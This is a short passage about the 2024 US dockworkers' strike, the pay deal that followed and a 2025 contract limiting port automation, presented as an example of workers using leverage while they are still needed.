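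People resist most effectively while they are still needed. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days and closed ports from Maine to Texas. Nobody else could unload the ships, so the employers gave way. The dockworkers' union won a pay rise of 62 per cent over six years and then, in January 2025, a contract that restricts automation at the ports.
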